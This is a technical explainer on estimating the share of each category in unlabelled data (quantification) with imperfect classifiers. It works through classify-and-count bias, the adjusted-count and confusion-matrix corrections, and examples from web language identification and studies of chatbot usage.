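# Estimating the Make-up of Unlabelled Test Data with Imperfect Classifiers and Clusters

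## The problem: the make-up of test data that carry no labels

A team at a company that runs a chat assistant has a million unlabelled user messages. It wants to know what fraction are about code, what fraction ask a medical question and what fraction are in Hindi. It needs only these percentages, not a label for each message. It might use them to build a test set with the same mix, or to see whether the mix has changed since the spring.

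Estimating such percentages from unlabelled data has its own literature. Machine-learning researchers call the problem quantification, and epidemiologists call it prevalence estimation. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), a book-length survey, lists four more names.

The simplest way to estimate the percentages is to have people read and label a random sample of messages. With a sample of 1,000, an estimate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is hard to improve on if the team needs the figure only once. Automatic estimates are more useful when the team wants new figures every week for a hundred topics, or when privacy rules prevent people from reading the messages.

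The standard model treats the test data as a mixture:

p_test(x) = Σ_k π_k p_k(x)

Here x is a single item, in this case a message. Each k is a component, one of the kinds of data that make up the whole, and p_k(x) is the probability of drawing message x from component k. The weight π_k is the component's test share, the true proportion of the test data that comes from it. The shares cannot be negative and they add up to 1. The formula describes picking a component at random, with probability π_k for component k, and then picking a message from that component. If the shares are 0.20 for code, 0.05 for medical questions and 0.75 for everything else, one draw in five comes from code on average. The team has a million messages drawn from the distribution on the left-hand side and wants to find the π_k on the right.

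The recipe gives every message exactly one component, but the categories the team wants to measure can overlap, since someone can ask about a rash in Hindi. The usual solution is to set up separate mixtures, one over topics and one over "Hindi" and "not Hindi". Esuli and colleagues note that treating each label as its own yes-or-no problem handles any overlap between labels.

### What a classifier contributes

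To estimate the shares, the team needs to know what each component looks like. It learns this from a reference set of items whose components it already knows. It trains a classifier on part of this set and uses the rest to measure how often the classifier errs. Below, m is the number of labelled items and n is the number of unlabelled ones, here a million.

Take a detector for code, and suppose the team tries it on 2,000 reference messages that it kept out of training, half of them code:

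| True component | Detector answers "code" | Detector answers "not code" |
|---|---|---|
| Code (1,000 messages) | 800 | 200 |
| Not code (1,000 messages) | 100 | 900 |

A table like this, which shows how often the classifier assigns each label to messages from each true component, is called a confusion matrix. The top row gives the true-positive rate, which is the fraction of code messages that the detector flags (80%). The bottom row gives the false-positive rate, which is the fraction of other messages that it wrongly flags (10%). The team chose to make half of these messages code, but that choice does not affect either rate because each is a fraction within one row.

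The separation J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect classifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the detector flags code and everything else equally often, so the fraction it flags doesn't depend on the true share of code (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). In medicine, the true-positive rate is called sensitivity and one minus the false-positive rate is called specificity, so J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With more than two components, the matrix has a row and a column for each, and no single J summarizes it.

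The counted share c is the proportion of the million messages that the detector labels as code. A clustering that sorts messages into unnamed groups can take the place of a classifier, because the labels do not need names for the count to be useful.

### Labelling each item and getting the proportions right

Esuli and colleagues distinguish two reasons for classifying survey answers. A phone company that asks customers whether they are satisfied wants to find the individuals who may leave, so that it can call them, and every misclassified answer matters. A fast-food chain that asks about onions in cheeseburgers only wants to know how many people like them, so if it misses one person who likes onions and wrongly counts one who doesn't, the two errors cancel out.

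Let FP be the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. Accurate labelling requires a small FP + FN, but an accurate count requires only a small |FP − FN|. Suppose the detector above is given 900 messages, of which 300 are code. It catches 240 of the 300 and misses 60, and it wrongly flags 60 of the other 600. It therefore mislabels 120 messages, but it flags exactly 300, so c equals π.

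An accurate classifier can easily misestimate the share of a rare component. If 100 of 10,000 messages are medical questions and a classifier finds 50 of them with no false alarms, it labels 99.5% of the messages correctly but reports half the true share. The 0.5% error rate is small relative to the whole dataset but large relative to a component that makes up only 1% of it.

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, notes that accurate classification is enough for an accurate count but isn't required, and that simple counting should work when two classes are very well separated, as with German and English news articles. The team's question about Hindi is probably this easy, at least for messages in Devanagari script, but the one about medical questions is not.

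### What has to stay the same

The mix of the million messages usually differs from that of the reference set. If the two were the same, the reference shares would already be the answer. Esuli and colleagues give the example of newswire stories from 2001, where the share about terrorism jumps in September. Sometimes the people who build the reference set cause the difference deliberately. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) starts from the medical case-control study, in which researchers recruit 50% patients and 50% healthy people. A classifier trained on that data is then applied to a population in which nobody knows how common the disease is.

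The reference set is useful only if it has something in common with the test data. The usual assumption is label shift, which means that only the shares π_k differ between the two sets, while each component p_k(x) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates this with a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. One week in January, the detector flags 5% of patients. Under label shift, an outbreak has changed how many people have pneumonia but not what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

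Under this assumption, error rates measured on the reference set also hold for the unlabelled data. A classifier's output depends only on the item it is given, so if code messages and other messages each look the same as before, the detector still flags 80% of the code messages and 10% of the rest. Lipton and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the shares, even from a biased and inaccurate classifier, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible, which with two components means that J is not zero.

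The component itself can also change. Suppose users asked short questions about Python last year, but this year they paste long error logs, of which the detector catches only 60%. If the true share of code stays at 20%, the counted share falls from 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 24% to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 20%. A team that still trusted the old rates would wrongly conclude that code had dropped from 20% of messages to about 14%.

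Under covariate shift, by contrast, the probability that a given item belongs to a component stays constant while some items become more or less common. Lipton and colleagues show that this assumption fails in an epidemic when the only evidence is a cough, because the chance that a cougher has pneumonia goes up. Under concept shift, the meaning of the label changes. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, give the example of news stories, which count as local or world news depending on where the reader lives.

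Which assumption fits depends partly on cause and effect. Label shift is most natural when the component causes the item, as when an author writes a text in a recognisable style. Chat messages seem to fit, since someone has a programming problem and then writes about it. Esuli and colleagues warn that it can be unclear which comes first, and that several kinds of shift may occur at once.

Saerens and colleagues offer a more practical check. The assumption holds if whoever assembled the reference set chose items only by their component, not by their content. A reference set of posts from a programming forum fails this check because the posts, though about code, are not a random sample of what people type into a chat assistant about code.

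### Shares of messages, conversations, users or tokens

The fraction of the data that is code depends on the unit we count. Suppose the service has 100 users. Ten are programmers who write only about code, and each has 5 conversations of 6 messages, with 400 tokens per message (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other 90 never mention code, and each has 2 conversations of 3 messages, with 100 tokens per message.

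| Unit counted | Code | Everything else | Share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Conversations | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| Messages | 300 | 540 | 36% |
| Tokens | 120,000 | 54,000 | 69% |

All four figures are correct. Someone planning computing capacity probably wants the last figure, and someone asking how many customers a better coding model would please wants the first.

Error rates also depend on the unit. If the detector misses 60 of the 300 code messages, its true-positive rate is 80%. But if the missed messages average 100 tokens, they hold only 6,000 of the 120,000 code tokens, and the detector catches 95% of code tokens. A rate measured per message can badly mislead a team that wants a share of tokens. Many messages from the same person also provide less information than the same number from different people, so n overstates the evidence when a few heavy users write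 most of the log.

Published studies do not always count the most obvious unit. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, counted users rather than comments, although comments went into their measurements. They studied 16,828 Reddit users after the site banned a large number of its communities in 2020, and estimated what proportion became more or less active, toxic or varied in where they posted, on a five-step scale.

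### How far off an estimate is

Suppose the true shares of code, medical questions and everything else are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, and the team's estimate is 0.26, 0.02 and 0.72. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03. Two measures turn them into one number, writing π̂_k for the estimated share and K for the number of components:

mean absolute error = (1/K) Σ_k |π_k − π̂_k| = 0.12 / 3 = 0.04

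overlap accuracy = 1 − ½ Σ_k |π_k − π̂_k| = 1 − 0.06 = 0.94

The factor of one half corrects for double counting, since any excess in one component is matched by an equal shortfall across the others. An overlap accuracy of 0.94 means that 6% of the total would have to move between components to make the estimate correct.

The two measures carry the same information for a fixed K, but for the same total difference, mean absolute error shrinks as the number of components grows. The total difference of 0.12, spread over thirty topics, would give a mean absolute error of 0.004. Esuli and colleagues give its largest possible value as 2(1 − π_min)/K, where π_min is the smallest true share. This is 0.63 in the example and less than 0.07 with thirty topics, so a mean absolute error is hard to interpret without K.

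Neither measure takes the size of a component into account. The estimate above misses three fifths of the medical questions, and this adds no more to the error than the slip from 0.75 to 0.72. Forman objects that estimating 41% when the truth is 45% is much less bad than estimating 1% when the truth is 5%. Esuli and colleagues think it depends on the use. An airline that estimates how many passengers will not turn up, so that it can sell their seats, loses the same amount from a five-point error at any level. An epidemiologist who estimates a cause of death at 1.01% when the truth is 0.01% has made a far worse mistake than one who estimates 11% when the truth is 10%. Relative absolute error suits uses like the epidemiologist's. It divides each difference by the true share, and needs a small correction when a true share is zero.

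Researchers can compute any of these only on labelled data, where they know the truth. A single sample gives a single number, so they usually make many samples with different mixes. Tessa and colleagues drew 1,000 test samples of 500 users each, set the shares at random every time, and averaged the error over all the samples.

### Where the methods come from

Epidemiologists were the first to address this problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Esuli and colleagues trace the idea back to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. The adjustment is still in use. Edwards and colleagues apply it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, and the estimated prevalence of HIV drops from a counted 5.3% to 2.4%. In machine learning,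 Saerens and colleagues (2002) wanted better classifications and estimated the shares as a by-product. They already described correction by confusion matrix as the standard procedure. Forman, at Hewlett-Packard, made the shares the goal and coined the term "quantification" in a series of papers that began in 2005 and ended with *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (Forman, 2008). In political science, Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, wanted the proportion of blogs or speeches in each category. They warned that a method with high accuracy on single documents can still get the proportions badly wrong, so they estimated the proportions directly. According to a follow-up, *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, this can fail when the meaning of language changes between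 training and test sets, that is, when label shift does not hold. These methods did not spread very far. When a research competition on the sentiment of tweets included a quantification task in 2016 and 2017, most entrants simply counted their classifier's labels. In 2018 Lipton and colleagues derived the confusion-matrix estimator again, for neural networks and with proofs about its error, and learned of the 1960s version only after they had submitted the paper.

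## Counting a classifier's labels: when errors cancel and when they do not

The entrants who simply counted labels in the tweet competition used the most obvious method, which the quantification literature calls "classify and count". With this method, the team reports the counted share c as if it were the true share π. The error in c depends on the detector's two error rates and on π.

The flagged messages come from two sources. A fraction π of all messages are code, and the detector flags a fraction TPR (the true-positive rate) of those. The other 1 − π are not code, and the detector flags a fraction FPR (the false-positive rate) of those too. The counted share is the sum:

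c = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)

Subtracting π gives the bias:

c − π = FPR·(1 − π) − (1 − TPR)·π

The first term is the false alarms and the second is the misses, both as fractions of all messages. They cancel at only one share:

π* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

For the running detector this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. The earlier example, in which 120 wrong labels among 900 messages still gave an exact count, worked only because a third of those messages were code. Elsewhere the same detector does worse:

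| True share of code | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Counted share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | +10 |
| 5% | 4% | 9.5% | 13.5% | +8.5 |
| 20% | 16% | 8% | 24% | +4 |
| 33.3% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 5% | 45% | −5 |
| 90% | 72% | 1% | 73% | −17 |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% | −20 |

Collecting the terms in π gives c = FPR + J·π, which for this detector is c = 0.1 + 0.7π. When the true share changes, the count changes by J times as much. If code grows from 20% to 30% of messages, the count goes from 24% to 31%, a rise of seven points instead of ten. The count understates relative growth more when the share is small. If the share doubles from 5% to 10%, the count goes from 13.5% to 17%, a rise of only about a quarter. As long as J is positive and the error rates stay the same, the team can still tell from a raw count that code is growing,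 even when they can't tell how much code there is.

Most classifiers produce a score, and moving the threshold on that score trades false alarms against misses. The team could pick the threshold at which the errors cancel and the count on the reference set is exactly right, but this would only set π* to that set's share, which the team already knew. Suppose a second detector catches half of the code messages and wrongly flags 2.6% of the rest. It counts a true share of 5% almost perfectly, although its J is only 0.47, but it reports 12% when the share rises to 20%.

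With more than two components, each false alarm for one component is a miss for another, so overcounts and undercounts add up to zero. Suppose there are twenty topics, and a classifier labels 81% of each topic's messages correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly, 1% to each of the other nineteen. Then c = 0.01 + 0.80π for every topic. A topic with 40% of the messages is counted at 33%, a topic with 0.5% is counted at 1.4%, and only a topic with 5% is counted correctly. The count therefore makes the mix look more even than it is. Real classifiers confuse some pairs of topics much more than others, so the distortion is less regular, but large topics still tend to lose messages to small ones.

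### Why rare components suffer most

Dividing the counted share by the true share gives the factor by which the count is off:

c / π = TPR + FPR·(1 − π)/π

The detector in the running example overstates a 5% component by a factor of 2.7, a 1% component by 10.7 and a 0.1% component by about 100. As π approaches zero, c approaches FPR, so the team would be measuring its detector's false-positive rate, and the estimate would hardly change if the component disappeared.

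The same problem appears in precision, the fraction of flagged items that really belong to the component. On the reference set, where half the messages are code, the detector's precision is 800/900, or 89%. At a true share of 5% it falls to 4/13.5, or 30%, and at 1% to 7.5%, because the same detector has far more non-code messages to flag by mistake for each code message. Precision measured on a balanced test set therefore does not apply to data with a different mix. The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, and the false-positive rate still apply, provided label shift holds.

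Recall and precision also give the factor by which the count is off. Recall is the number of correctly flagged items divided by the number that belong to the component, and precision is the same number divided by the number flagged. Recall divided by precision is therefore the number flagged over the number that belong, which is c/π. For the 5% case, this is 0.80/0.296 = 2.7, as above.

### Languages on the web

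People who build text collections from web crawls ran into this problem on a very large scale. Caswell and colleagues' (2020) baseline language identifier had a median F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 98% on benchmark data. When people checked the text it had collected from the web, its median precision was 5%, according to *OpenLID-v3* (2026).

*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) repeats their arithmetic. Suppose a language has 10,000 documents in a crawl of 100 billion, and the identifier has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It finds 9,900 of the language's documents and wrongly labels 10 million others as that language. The counted share is about a thousand times the true share, although J is 0.99. This identifier's errors would cancel only for a language that made up about 1% of the crawl.

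Two years later Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) found that the automatic language labels of many large datasets were inaccurate. The usual remedy is to filter the output again. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for collecting web text in many languages, recommends filtering with lists of words that a real document in the language should contain. Native speakers checked the results for Gilaki, Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic by labelling 2,000 random documents. According to *FineWeb2*, the false-positive rate is often low for a language unlike any of the large ones, but problems arise when a large language is closely related. For example, if even a small fraction of German pages were mislabelled as Bavarian, they could outnumber the real Bavarian pages.

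Identifiers have improved since 2020, but not enough to remove the problem. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, mark the language of web text line by line. The result is 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties. They then ran eight widely used identifiers on these lines and on older test sets. Four of them scored as follows, averaged over the languages each one supports:

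| Identifier | F1 on clean translated sentences | F1 on web text |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |

The two columns cover different sets of languages, so not all of the drop is due to the web. The web scores may also be too high. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find candidate texts for the volunteers, because a language like Gilaki is too rare on the web to find by reading random pages. The test therefore excludes any text that all of those identifiers missed.

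For a count, the false-positive rate is more informative than F1. On the 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, the false-positive rate averaged across all the test sets ranges from 0.1% for GlotLID to 1.4% for CLD3. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, a language that makes up 0.1% of the crawl would appear to make up 0.19%, nearly double its true share. Large language models did not do better. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored close to GlotLID on the 76 languages (91.8 against 93.5) but much lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6).

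The lowest false positive rates come from systems that distinguish very many languages. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports 0.0020% for its new identifier, UniLID, against 0.0027% for fastText. In the example with 10,000 documents, using UniLID instead of fastText would cut the number of wrongly labelled documents from 2.7 million to 2.0 million, which is still 200 for every real one. These rates were measured on test sets of proper sentences. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* lists some causes of false positives on the web, including emoji, garbled PDFs, outdated fonts, and text with a space between every letter. A clean test set contains few of these, so the rate measured on it is likely to be too low.

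### Topic shares in studies of chatbot use

Studies of what people do with chatbots have the same problem as the team, and they mostly report raw counts. The largest, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), is by OpenAI and academic economists. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a small model, GPT-5-mini, assign one message from each to one of 24 categories. They report that 4.2% of messages concern computer programming and 1.9% relationships and personal reflection.

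Other researchers have since applied similar categories to data from outside OpenAI. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations that users of five chatbots had published through share links, and used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to label each user message. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), from Microsoft, sorted Bing Copilot conversations from 227 countries by purpose, such as schooling, paid work or leisure.

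All four checked the model's labels against human ones, on samples that were tiny compared with the full data. The sample size for Chatterji and colleagues comes from Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog commentary on their study. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Study | Data labelled by the model | Human-labelled sample | Agreement |
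|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | about 1.1 million messages | 149 conversations | human annotators with each other on topics: kappa 0.46 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations | 194 conversations | model with human: kappa 0.82 for purpose, 0.55 for intent |
| Yan and colleagues | 142,808 conversations | 100 English messages | model with human on topics: 82% accuracy |
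| Daepp and Slaughter | 686,722 conversations | 756 conversations | model with human consensus on purpose: kappa 0.74 |

A classifier's accuracy limits the error of a count. Each wrong label moves one item from its true component to another, so the overlap accuracy of the counted shares cannot be lower than the accuracy of the labels. If the 82% of Yan and colleagues held for all their messages, at most 18% of the total would be in the wrong component. It probably doesn't hold exactly, since 38% of their conversations are not in English and the check covered only English. The limit is also loose because mistakes can cancel, and we can't tell from a figure such as 82% or a kappa of 0.74 whether they do.

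Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's classifier of purpose shows how a reliable classifier can still give a biased count. It sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and it agrees with the human labels on 88% of the sample, which leaves about 23 errors. In 15 of these, it labelled a personal conversation as work. Even if every other error took a conversation out of the work category, the sample's count of work would be at least 3 points too high, which is a lot for a category with a reported share of 20.8%. The bias understates personal use, so correcting it would strengthen the study's main finding that personal use is the majority in all four countries.

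The human-labelled samples contain very few conversations on rare topics. At the shares that Chatterji and colleagues report, 149 conversations would include about six on programming and three on relationships. Such a sample is too small to show whether the classifier's false-positive rate for a topic is 0.2% or 1%, and a rate of 1% would account for half of a counted share of 1.9%. To protect privacy, no person read the ChatGPT messages, so the human labels are for conversations from WildChat, a public collection from a different website. The error rates measured there apply to ChatGPT only if, say, programming questions look similar on both sites.

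### One class counted at about twice its size

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also sorted conversations by intent into Asking, Doing and Expressing, plus a residual class. By early 2026, the classifier assigned roughly a fifth of conversations in each country to Expressing, in which the user shares feelings, statements or reflections. Against the human labels, its recall on this class was 0.78 and its precision 0.35. The classifier's count would therefore be 0.78 / 0.35 ≈ 2.2 times the true count, and a reported 20% would mean a true share of about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella call the raw share a "noisy upper bound".

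The factor of 2.2 holds only if precision is 0.35, and precision depends on the true share. The history of the count gives a reason to doubt that figure. Since c = FPR + J·π, the count cannot fall below the false-positive rate when J is positive. If precision was 0.35 when the count was 20%, false alarms made up 13% of all conversations, which implies a false-positive rate of about 14%. If that rate had been constant, the count could never have been below 14%, but the count for Expressing started at a few percent.

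The false-positive rate may have been about 4% all along, or it may have risen. If it was constant, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.35 when the true share is 2.7% but 0.84 when it is 21.6%, and the recent figure of 20% would be nearly right. If it rose, some of the reported growth comes from additional false positives. One of the researchers read 100 conversations labelled Expressing from each country and found that nearly all of them contained a request for information, advice or a task, which favours the second explanation. Users who describe their symptoms at length before asking about a medicine are still asking, but the classifier may be more likely to mistake their messages for expression. The sample used to estimate precision is too small to decide between the explanations, since a precision of 0.35 could come from 14 correct out of 40 flagged, or from 7 out of 20.

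### Conversations rarer than one in a thousand

The shares that matter most for safety are smaller still. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of conversation:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
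| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide uses a wider definition than the user figure, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A footnote compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick. The test flags 90 of them and about 1,000 healthy people, so a raw count of positive results would be about eleven times the true number of cases.

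One message in 10,000 is also the rate that OpenAI gives for signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of such messages would flag 0.018% of all messages if its false-positive rate were 0.01%, and 0.058%, about three times as many, if that rate were 0.05%. Telling these two detectors apart would take tens of thousands of labelled ordinary messages, since in 1,000 of them one detector would raise 0.1 false alarms on average and the other 0.5.

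Counting users instead of messages makes the requirement stricter. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, a false-positive rate of 0.01% per message could wrongly flag up to 0.26% of users in a week, more than any of the three user figures in the table. A credible estimate at this level needs either a far lower error rate or a second check on whatever the detector flags. It can also correct the count using the detector's measured error rates, as the next section explains.

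### Samples that do not represent the users

The formulas so far describe the data that the team has. If those data are not a fair sample of the conversations the team wants to measure, the estimate is wrong even with a perfect classifier. Suppose programming makes up 4% of conversations, and a programming conversation is six times as likely as any other to be sampled. Programming's share of the sample is then 0.04 × 6 / (0.04 × 6 + 0.96) = 20%. The estimate from a perfect classifier would be 20%, and collecting more conversations in the same way would narrow the error bars without moving the estimate towards 4%.

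WildChat, the best-known case, gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a website for developers in return for permission to publish their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) ran the same classifiers on WildChat and on a random sample of Bing Copilot conversations from 2024. By the end of the period they studied, looking up simple facts made up 49.2% of Copilot conversations and 16.6% of WildChat's, while generating text made up 11.6% of Copilot's and 55.3% of WildChat's. They found that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains many prompts that share an identical template, as if a program had sent them. An earlier draft by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella estimates that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven relative to the donated histories they studied.

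Researchers still use WildChat to describe national populations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified a majority of the dataset's 37,845 Australian conversations as work-related, whereas Chatterji and colleagues put work at 27% of ChatGPT messages worldwide in June 2025. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Ma and colleagues count academic activity as work and the question given to the OpenAI classifier is about "work/employment". Part of it may be real. But people who seek out a developer website for free access to a model are also likely to differ from the average Australian user, and the 37,845 conversations alone cannot be used to separate that effect from the other two.

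The other studies have the same weakness in different forms. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through a site for paid online tasks, which they suspect is one reason advice on earning money online is so prominent in their data. Yan and colleagues see only what users chose to publish. Daepp and Slaughter took at most 250 users from each country and dropped anyone with fewer than five conversations, which suits comparisons between countries but not a worldwide total. Even Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, users under 18, and people who were not logged in or had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

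Correcting such a sample requires information from outside it. OpenAI knows how many messages its users send each day, so Chatterji and colleagues could reweight their sample to match the daily totals. For WildChat, a similar correction would require knowing how much more likely programmers were than other people to use the site, which we can't learn from error rates measured on labelled messages.

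## Correcting the counts with the classifier's known error rates

Under label shift, the counted share depends on the true share through c = FPR + J·π. The team gets c from its million messages and measures FPR and J on the reference set, which leaves π as the only unknown. Solving for it gives the adjusted count:

π̂ = (c − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting FPR removes the share that the detector would flag if no message were about code. Dividing by J corrects for the count rising by only J points for each extra point of code. The example detector has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, so a counted share of 13.5% becomes (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 5%. Likewise, 24% becomes 20% and 73% becomes 90%, and all three results match the true shares. If the error rates are right, the adjusted count gives the true share at any mix, while the raw count is exact only when a third of the messages are code.

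The correction can raise or lower the count, even for a single classifier. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) estimates how many sentences in a collection express a given value. In one example, the correction raises the share from 11.3% to 14% in manifestos and lowers it from 7.7% to 6% in news. Both corrections are consistent with a classifier that catches 50% of the relevant sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others. After correction, the value is 2.3 times as common in manifestos as in news, up from about 1.5 times in the raw counts.

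Researchers have recently begun using the formula in tests where one language model grades another's answers. The component is "correct answers", and its share is the accuracy of the model under test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both use Rogan and Gladen's version, which has sensitivity and specificity in place of TPR and FPR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that researchers can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for many models, as long as both rates are the same for every model. The team with the chat messages can likewise measure its detector's error rates once and use them to correct a new count every week.

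### Counts too low to correct

If the share of items the classifier labels positive is below its false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a language model that judged whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. On pairs with known answers, it accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-positive rate was about 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the model accepted a smaller percentage of pairs than that.

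A count of zero is even less informative when the detector misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checks automated transaction agents for defects and finds only about a fifth of them. The model flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction could recover the true share. In a batch with ten defects, a detector with a TPR of 20% misses all of them about one time in nine, so a count of zero is consistent with either no defects or several.

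Both error rates must also refer to the unit that the team counts. *Catching One in Five* estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, but offers this only as an illustration, because its recall figure is per pattern of defect and the formula needs recall per turn of the conversation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem for shares weighted by exposure, where posts count for more when more people see them. If widely seen posts are harder to judge than average, error rates from an ordinary validation sample give the wrong correction.

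### Several components at once

With more than two components, the team needs the whole confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier sorts documents into general web pages, code and academic papers, and the reference set shows how often it gives each label:

| True component | Labelled web | Labelled code | Labelled academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
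| Academic | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The web count consists of 90% of the web pages, 10% of the code and 20% of the academic papers. In general, writing A_jk for the probability that the classifier gives label j to an item from component k:

c_j = Σ_k A_jk π_k, or in matrix form c = Aπ

Two different mixes show what the classifier does to the shares:

| | Web | Code | Academic | Items mislabelled | Overlap accuracy of the count |
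|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares, first mix | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Counted shares | 59% | 28% | 13% | 15% | 97% |
| True shares, second mix | 10% | 10% | 80% | | |
| Counted shares | 26% | 16.5% | 57.5% | 27% | 77.5% |

In the first mix, most of the errors cancel. In the second, academic papers lose far more documents than they gain.

To correct the second count, the team solves c = Aπ for π. Because the shares add up to 1, the academic share is 1 − π_web − π_code, and only two unknowns remain. Putting this into the equations for the web count and the code count gives:

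0.70 π_web − 0.10 π_code = 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06

−0.05 π_web + 0.70 π_code = 0.165 − 0.10 = 0.065

Seven times the upper equation plus the lower one gives 4.85 π_web = 0.485, so π_web = 0.1. Then π_code = 0.1, and the remaining 0.8 is academic. For the first mix, the right-hand sides are 0.39 and 0.18, and the same steps give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Tashe (2024), in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, notes that in general K components need only K − 1 such equations if the team uses the fact that the shares sum to 1 as the last equation.

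Applying the two-class formula to each component separately is simpler but usually gives wrong estimates. The classifier mistakes 10% of code and 20% of academic papers for web pages, so its false-positive rate for "web" depends on the mix of the other components. In a reference set with equal numbers of each component, the rate is 15%, and the formula gives (0.26 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 14.7% for a web count of 26%, instead of the correct 10%. The same method gives 12.4% for code and 80% for academic papers, so the three estimates add up to 107%. Separate corrections work only when the classifier mistakes every other component for the given one equally often, as in the earlier example of twenty topics.

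### Hard and soft matrices

So far the classifier has given each item a single label, which produces a hard confusion matrix. Most classifiers also output a probability for each label, and the team can average these probabilities instead of counting labels. Averaging over the reference items of each component gives a soft confusion matrix A, and averaging over the test items gives c. The equation c = Aπ still holds, because under label shift the average output for code messages, for example, is the same in both sets.

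Suppose a detector gives code messages an average probability of 0.7 of being code, and other messages 0.2. If the average over the test data is 0.25, the share of code is (0.25 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 10%. The probabilities do not have to be calibrated, because the reference set gives the detector's average output for each component.

Lipton and colleagues recommend soft matrices when a component is so rare in the reference set that the classifier never picks it as the most likely label. The hard matrix then has only zeros for that predicted label, so it has no inverse. The soft matrix may still have one, as long as the classifier gives the label a higher probability on items that belong to it than on others. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, say that, in general, whether soft outputs work better depends on the problem and on the quality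 of the probabilities.

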